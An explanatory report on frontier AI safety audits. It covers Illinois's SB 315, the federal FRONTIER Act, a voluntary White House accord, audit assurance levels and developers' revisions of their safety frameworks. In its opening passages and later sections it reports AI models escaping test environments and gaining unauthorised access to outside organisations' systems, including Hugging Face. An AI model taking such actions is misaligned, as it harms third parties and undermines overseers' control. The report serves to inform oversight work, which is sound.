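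Anthropic's experience shows how much the number of known incidents depends on the search for them. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 transcripts from its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

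The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while preparing files for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the search worked, but Claude might have missed a different kind of incident.

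The four incidents happened because someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. In AISI's tests of Mythos 5, internet access was deliberate. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows such access as standard, and AISI (2026) describes extensive work since then on security and monitoring.

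Incident records can also correct conclusions that developers drew from tests. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incident disclosures.

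## Who audits frontier AI developers, and how could an audit stay up to date?

Outside evaluators such as METR can examine frontier models only as far as developers let them. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will examine the company more than the model, mainly by checking whether the developer follows its own safety framework. This framework is a published account of how the developer will assess and limit severe risks. Other US audit plans are voluntary or still before Congress. Researchers have designed a more demanding kind of audit, in which each finding expires when the system it describes changes.

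### What the Illinois auditor must report

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, making Illinois the first state to require audits of large AI developers and the third to have safety rules for them, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

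Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law does not cover a company that builds an equally dangerous model with less computation.

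From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The yearly audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports about new models and honest statements about risk
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations
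- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework
- the methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". Suppose a framework promises a test for biological risks before every release, and the developer skips the test for one of its 12 releases. One auditor might call that substantial compliance with a single deviation, while another might fail the developer because the untested model was its most capable. EY dealt with a similar gap in the EU's platform audits by choosing a 5 per cent limit, and auditors in Illinois will have to set their own limits.

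The Act also does not specify the period that an audit must cover. An auditor could examine the controls as they stand in one week, although a careful one would sample from the whole year. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit either. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the only fixed time limit starts when the developer receives the report. An audit that begins in late 2028 could easily produce its first public findings in 2029.

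Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies each redaction. The officials get the same redacted version as the public. For example, if an auditor found that too many employees could copy a model's files, the developer could reasonably hide the details from the public, but the attorney general would have no right to see them either.

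### Recommendations that a developer can ignore

The Illinois Act doesn't require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, or even to answer them. The next year's auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer acted on them, so fixes may go unverified. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that rejects its auditor's advice to publish its reasons.

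The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, hire an auditor, publish a required document or report a serious incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor's findings therefore have more force when they show a violation. Suppose the framework promises that a safety team will review every release. If the auditor finds that two releases were not reviewed, the developer has broken its framework and could be fined. If the team reviews every release but reports to a product manager who routinely overrules it, the developer may still be complying with its framework, and could then ignore a recommendation to make the team independent without being fined.

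The fines are small for these companies. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of that revenue, whereas the EU can fine a platform up to 6 per cent. Lawsuits may worry developers more. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. A company that ignored a published warning would find it harder to defend itself after an accident, which gives it a reason to fix the problem but also gives its lawyers a reason to press for mild wording in the report.

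Between audits, the state will depend on what developers tell it. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It must also publish a report with each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Its framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the developer has a good deal of control over when a modified model requires a report.

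### California and New York rely on disclosure

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, which use the same thresholds for computation and revenue:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2028 | Not required | Not required |
| First duties apply | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
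| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each developer decides what those third parties examine, and the laws don't require an independent party to confirm that the developer has followed its own framework. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

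The Illinois audits could still be useful in California and New York. The three states' laws are likely to cover the same developers, and regulators in the other two states will be able to read the published reports. If a report described a departure from a developer's framework, those regulators could ask the developer about it under their own laws.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on the following deadlines with a White House task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor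 model safety'*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

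The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet its own deadline by signing a contract, before anyone has examined anything. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors may start a month before the companies have the standards they will be audited against. In that month the auditors could review the companies' existing frameworks or help plan the audit, but they could hardly judge whether controls meet minimum standards that don't exist yet.

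Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no set penalty. But the accord could bring in auditors a year before Illinois does. If they publish their methods, later auditors could learn from their mistakes.

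The accord is a voluntary promise, so it is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if that document requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require audits nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, one member of Congress was still pushing for a committee to consider and amend it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had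 reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier adds to the duties of the one below:

| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Outside check |
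|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size, if it has trained a frontier model | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Because the tiers depend on spending as well as revenue, the bill would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $100 million a year would face a yearly audit under the bill but not in Illinois.

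A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but the bill gives no one the power to lower them. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. If a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today needs a fifth as many in two years, a new developer could build it without ever becoming subject to an audit.

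The yearly audit for large developers closely follows the one in Illinois. The verifier has a harder job than the auditor, who checks whether a developer keeps to its framework. The verifier must judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $20 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, an expected loss of $10 billion, and fails if it is 3 per cent, an expected loss of $30 billion. Nobody can currently measure that chance precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 3 per cent, so verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

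The bill is much more specific about what happens after a finding. A verifier must report at least every six months, and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The steps after that are as follows:

1. Within 14 days, the developer sends the verifier a description of what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
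2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

This is better than Illinois's arrangement, but the opinion may concern only a plan. A developer that promised on day 14 to retrain a safety filter could receive a favourable opinion on day 21 without having retrained it. The Under Secretary could then order a separate assessment of whether the developer had carried out the recommendations. Without such an order, the repair would probably go unchecked until the next regular report, up to six months later.

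The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for failing to submit its plan or for materially misrepresenting it. It lists no separate fine for submitting an honest plan and then not carrying it out. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits may never begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area, a clause aimed at laws such as those in Illinois, California and New York. States might have more freedom to license or register auditors, because the clause as summarised concerns obligations on developers.

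### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. One auditor may have relied on a questionnaire, while another searched the company's records and tested its systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Feasibility in January 2026 |
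|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
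| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims a safety filter checks every answer its chatbot gives. At the lowest level, an auditor might test the chatbot and accept the company's word that all customers get the same version. At the second level, the auditor might also read the settings on the company's servers and interview the engineers who can change them. At the third, the auditor might trace every route to the model, including those only employees use. At the highest level, the auditor would have to establish that the company hadn't prepared a special set of servers and records for the audit.

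METR's review of Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, seems to belong near the bottom of this scale. An Illinois audit could be stronger in some ways, because the auditor will have a legal right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit. But the Act doesn't mention interviews or access to systems, whereas the federal bill covers "personnel" and "systems" as well as records. That broader access could matter, because an auditor who saw only the policy and the ticked boxes would have found nothing wrong at the lender whose officers stopped reading loan refusals.

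Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They also want auditors to examine models that only employees can use, since a model can do harm before its release. The auditor would choose the measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. Such an audit would go well beyond checking whether the company follows its own framework.

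Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may benefit if audits become common. But the four levels would also expose weak audits, including their own, because readers of an AAL-1 conclusion would know that the auditor took much of the company's information on trust.

### When somebody changes the safety filter

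Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

In March, an auditor sends a chatbot 2,000 requests for help with making a biological weapon. The model refuses 1,800 of them. A filter, which is a separate program that checks answers before users see them, blocks 190 of the other 200. Ten dangerous answers get through, or 0.5 per cent. The auditor confirms the developer's claim that fewer than 1 per cent do, and lists what the finding depends on:

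| Assumption | How the auditor checks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The model is version 4.1 | Software reads the version in use | Every hour |
| The filter is version 12, with the same strictness setting | Software compares a digital fingerprint of the filter and its settings | Every hour |
| The filter reads every answer | Software sends test messages that the filter should block, through the app and the API | Every day |
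| Attackers have no new method that defeats these defences | The auditor reviews incidents and published attacks | After each major event |
| Safety staff approve every change to the filter | The auditor interviews staff and samples approval records | Every year |

The table combines the automated, event-driven and periodic checks in the proposal.

On May 4, engineers make the filter less strict because it has been blocking biology students. Within an hour, the fingerprint no longer matches and the finding lapses. The March test no longer supports a conclusion about the system that people are using, though the system hasn't necessarily become dangerous.

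The auditor tests the new filter with 2,000 fresh requests. The model again refuses 1,800, but the filter blocks only 140 of the other 200. Sixty dangerous answers get through, or 3 per cent, so the developer's claim is now false. The developer trains a better filter that can distinguish coursework requests from weapons requests, and the auditor tests it with another fresh set. If fewer than 1 per cent get through, allowing for chance, the auditor issues a new finding that names this latest filter. Reusing the March requests would be a weaker check, because the developer could have adjusted the filter to block those requests.

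The auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole audit. A finding about how well the developer protects its model files still holds, because it doesn't depend on the filter. But the auditor should ask who approved the change on May 4. If the engineers bypassed the safety staff, the finding about approvals no longer holds either, and a better filter won't fix that.

Without these conditions, the March conclusion could stay on the developer's website until the following March, ten months after it stopped being true.

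Automatic lapsing is difficult in practice because developers change their systems constantly. If this developer updated its filter every week and each new test took three days, the finding would be out of date more than 40 per cent of the time. Readers would soon ignore the word "lapsed", and the developer might delay useful updates to keep the finding from lapsing.

One remedy is for the auditor and developer to agree in advance on which changes would leave a finding valid. For example, the March finding could remain valid after an update if the new filter still blocked at least 94 per cent of a secret set of 1,000 dangerous answers. Software could run that test before each release. Because the limit is fixed, small relaxations that added up to a large one would fail the test, provided that the set stayed secret and resembled current attacks. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work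 on a similar principle.

The automated checks are also only as reliable as the data they use. The developer's own computers would report the fingerprint, and a dishonest developer could report the old one after changing the filter. An auditor at a low assurance level would have to trust the report. At the highest level, the auditor would need proof that the filter it had examined was the one reading users' answers. Some of the research that Brundage and colleagues call for is meant to make such audits possible.

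The FRONTIER Act includes a slower version of this idea. A verifier would have seven days to report that new information or a changed model had invalidated an earlier favourable conclusion. Suppose the verifier decided on May 10 that the weaker filter invalidated its conclusion. Its report would be due by May 17. If the developer received it that day, its reply would be due by May 24, the verifier's opinion on the reply by May 31, and the developer's response to the government by June 7. The weaker filter could remain in use all that time unless the government intervened. The process also begins only when the verifier learns of the change and judges it important, while a fingerprint check would flag any change to the filter.

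Illinois has no equivalent. An audit report there can describe a system that no longer exists, and the Act doesn't require the auditor or the developer to mark the report as out of date.

### Are there enough auditors?

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in May that the audit requirement was impossible to meet. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but NetChoice argued that nobody had written such standards for the safety of frontier models, nobody certified auditors in this field, and no established method existed, so developers would have to hire auditors who didn't exist or risk a fine. NetChoice asked the legislators to remove the requirement, or at least to commission a study and delay the audits until the standards and auditors existed.

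The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law gives them a reason to do so. It also argues that the audit is fairly modest, since the auditor compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework and doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe.

NetChoice is right that recognised standards are missing, and Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. These gaps don't make an audit impossible. Any competent auditor can use dates and records to check whether a developer ran a promised test before a release, though judging whether the test was good takes more specialised knowledge.

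The EU's platform audits give some support to both sides. Auditors carried them out even though the law left many terms undefined, so an audit can be possible without a standard. But their methods differed so much that readers couldn't compare the results. Illinois could have the same problem if each auditor decides for itself what "substantially complied" means. The NYU center suggests that the state's emergency management agency could reduce this risk by publishing non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

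The audit's modest scope is also a drawback, because an audit against a weak framework provides little assurance. The NYU center points out that some published frameworks contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could say a company had broken. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate testing", rather than to test every release for biological risks, almost certainly can't fail its audit. Fines for breaking a framework give developers another reason to write a vague one, or to weaken it before an audit.

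Brundage and colleagues suggest increasing the supply of auditors through an accreditation programme that certifies them at different levels and in different specialities. Several organisations could also combine their skills in one audit. The federal bill similarly lets a verifier subcontract part of the work while remaining responsible for all of it. Outside the safety laws, demand for audits could also come from insurers and government departments. A department could refuse to buy an AI system for a hospital or the armed forces until its developer had passed an audit at a stated level.

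### Paying the auditor and checking its work

In Illinois, the developer will choose its auditor and pay the fee. The Act forbids either company from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. Those rules prevent an obvious bribe, but the auditor still has a reason to please its client. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the work for five years. A harsh report doesn't reduce this year's fee, but it may put at risk the $8 million the auditor would earn over the next four years. The developer can hire another auditor, as X did after its first auditor criticised its handling of risk.

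The Act also leaves "financial interest" undefined. The term seems to cover owning shares, but it might not cover a separate contract under which the auditor's firm advises the developer on safety. The firm could then audit controls it had helped design. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to advise their clients like this, and Illinois could have copied that rule.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose all their financial relationships with developers. They propose standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

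Illinois could instead choose the auditor itself and pay it from a common fund. From 2027, each large developer must pay a share of the state's costs of running the Act, and the state could collect audit fees in the same way. A developer would then have no power to dismiss an auditor for a critical report. But the state would need enough expertise to choose well, and a badly chosen auditor would be harder to replace.

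Developers can also make follow-up difficult without influencing the audit's conclusion. The Illinois Act lets them restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents, and require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises. This is reasonable because an auditor's laptop could be easier to steal from than the developer's own network. But an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to tell the next year whether a control has got worse, and a new auditor will have even less to compare. The Act requires the developer to keep the full report, but doesn't require anyone to keep the underlying evidence. The federal bill would require very large developers and their verifiers to keep both the report and the supporting materials for at least five years.

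A careless audit can be hard to recognise from outside, especially after redactions. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US non-profit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It would write standards, subject to final approval by the government, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would sit outside the government so that it could adapt as quickly as the private sector. Each year it could, for instance, select five completed audits, repeat some of the tests, and check whether the auditors had missed anything important.

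The FRONTIER Act would give this supervision to the Under Secretary, who would license verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and get approval for its methods and its plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The second ground is unusual, and it is valuable because it covers tests that no longer measure the danger.

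A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could defend itself by proving that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make the repair. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems that their clients would rather leave out. But the bill would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade more firms to enter the market, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work.

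The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Illinois has no licensing scheme for auditors. The Illinois Act fines developers, but it sets no penalty for an auditor who approves a company without looking closely, and it assigns nobody to check whether this happens.

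## What happens when a developer changes its own safety framework?

A developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. When Illinois's yearly audits begin, a company may therefore pass because it replaced the promises it wasn't keeping. An auditor has to read the old versions of the framework as well as the current one to tell whether this happened.

### One late test, three verdicts

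In an invented example, a developer's framework promises a test for dangerous capabilities every three months. The developer tests its model on January 1, June 1 and November 1. On July 1 it changes the promise to every six months. An auditor who arrives in December can ask three questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the developer follow the current version? | Yes. Both gaps were five months, and the limit is six. |
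| Did it follow the version in force at each date? | No. The test due on April 1 took place two months late. The November test was on time, because the new limit already applied. |
| Did the revision weaken protection? | Probably. A dangerous capability can now go unnoticed for six months instead of three. |

The second answer depends on when the developer revised its promise. If it had done so on March 31, the day before the test was due, it would have followed both versions without changing any of its test dates. Then only the answer to the third question would have indicated a problem.

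The hardest question is whether testing less often weakens the framework, because a less frequent test may be more thorough. Suppose a developer replaces a quick test every three months, which finds half of all dangerous capabilities, with a thorough test every six months, which finds 90 per cent. If a capability appears just after a test, two quick tests have a 75 per cent chance of finding it within six months, provided that they miss things independently. The thorough test has a 90 per cent chance, but only at the end of the six months. An auditor would have to decide whether finding more capabilities is worth finding them later. If the developer had tested less often without improving the test, the change would clearly have weakened the framework.

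A similar but much milder case occurred at Anthropic, which in October 2024 reviewed how well it had followed its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit and was extending the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It also listed three other shortfalls, such as leaving out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In three of the four cases, the remedy included changing the policy's text. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the delay if the company hadn't reported it, but they also had to take its word that the longer interval led to better tests.

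### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most disputed revision was Anthropic's, in February 2026. Until then, the company had set capability levels and the safeguards that each one required. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The promise applied whatever other companies did.

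Version 3.0 replaced it with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry list. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

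- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

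Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. A company is also under the most pressure to continue in this situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but an auditor can't easily show that a company failed to consider something.

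Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company alone. A RAND report on protecting model files described its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

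Semafor reported that an executive put the argument about competitors more bluntly to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument is strongest if rivals would soon reach the same capabilities with weaker safeguards, because a pause would add little safety. It is weaker if a pause by a leading company would push governments to act or make rivals more careful, as Anthropic had once hoped. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Any developer can use the same reasoning. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, giving companies a reason to loosen them further.

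Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A leading developer can evidently stop for a short time without a law or an agreement with its rivals. But two weeks is much shorter than the pause that Anthropic's old policy might have required, so this doesn't show that a company could stop for a year.

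For an auditor, the revision replaced one difficult judgement with another. Under the old policy, the auditor had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic itself determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that crossing it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Under the new policy, the auditor also has to know what competitors have built and how safe it is, which Anthropic admits it will often not know itself.

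### "Quietly weakened"?

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using safety branding to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the February decision on pauses. The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), counts more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also a co-founder of xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

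"Weakened" is a fair description of the change to the pause commitment, since the old policy required a pause in some situations where the new one only requires Anthropic to think about it. "Quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation of what had gone wrong with the old one. It also keeps every earlier version online, although only half come with a marked-up comparison, and version 3.0 does not. The statement also covers much more than the framework, so the number of signatures is little indication of how many people object to this revision.

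Anthropic's revisions have gone in both directions, as its own changelog shows:

| Version | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that could greatly help state weapons programmes | A promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Protection of some model files against sophisticated insiders |
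| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | The promise to pause whatever competitors do |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Nothing |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose that the company has redacted part of a public report | Full reports for all staff with regular clearance; at least 200 employees now get them |

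An auditor can't tell whether protection improved by counting the changes, because they differ so much in importance. Timing matters too. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in the same month that it first put that set of safeguards into effect. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. That is plausible, but a company that finds a requirement hard to meet could also narrow it just before it takes effect, so an auditor should ask for evidence of how and when the company reached its decision.

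Changing a definition can matter as much as changing a promise. Version 3.4 clarifies that a model has not crossed the threshold for automating AI research if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI but stays level with it, AI accounts for half the progress, yet the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. Both promises to delay depend on this threshold, so the clarification also affects when they would apply.

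### Promises replaced by reports

The duties Anthropic added in 2026 mostly require it to publish information. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, its safeguards and the remaining danger. It must then either keep its safeguards as the report describes them or report noteworthy changes. Anthropic can therefore weaken a safeguard and still follow the policy if it reports the change, although the policy also calls for a "strong attempt" to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk.

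The roadmap works in the same way. Anthropic calls its contents public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has finished or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, by January 1, 2027. On October 19, 2026, it announced that it had completed the goal on October 6. Readers can use the archive to check that Anthropic didn't change the goal or its date afterwards, but they still have to rely on the company's own comparison of its automated system with the outsiders.

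About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. That review could answer the second audit question, about the version in force at each date, but it would need some care because the company operated under six versions, from 2.2 to 3.4, between January and July 2026. The review does not address the third question, since it covers procedure and not outcomes. The August *Risk Report* (2026) does have a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, where an outside reviewer of that document could start.

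### OpenAI drops a risk and Google adds one

Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and its main revision so far came in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, and stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models are. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would instead deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

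The revision, which came ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, also changed the conditions for release and made some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on its competitors. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a "high" risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Fortune adds that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that for any such adjustment it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

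A second rewrite began in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was the break-in at Hugging Face, and another was that Astra, then unreleased, seemed to be approaching the "critical" level for hacking. Nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI has since required monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which increases computation by about 20 per cent. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

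OpenAI therefore tightened a control before it had finished rewriting its framework, and it kept applying the existing version in the meantime. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached the critical level under that version and needed stronger safeguards. This is better than changing a threshold just before a model crosses it. The auditor's third question will apply to the finished rewrite, and a useful test would be to assess Astra's results under both versions. If the new version required fewer safeguards for the same model, OpenAI would need to explain why.

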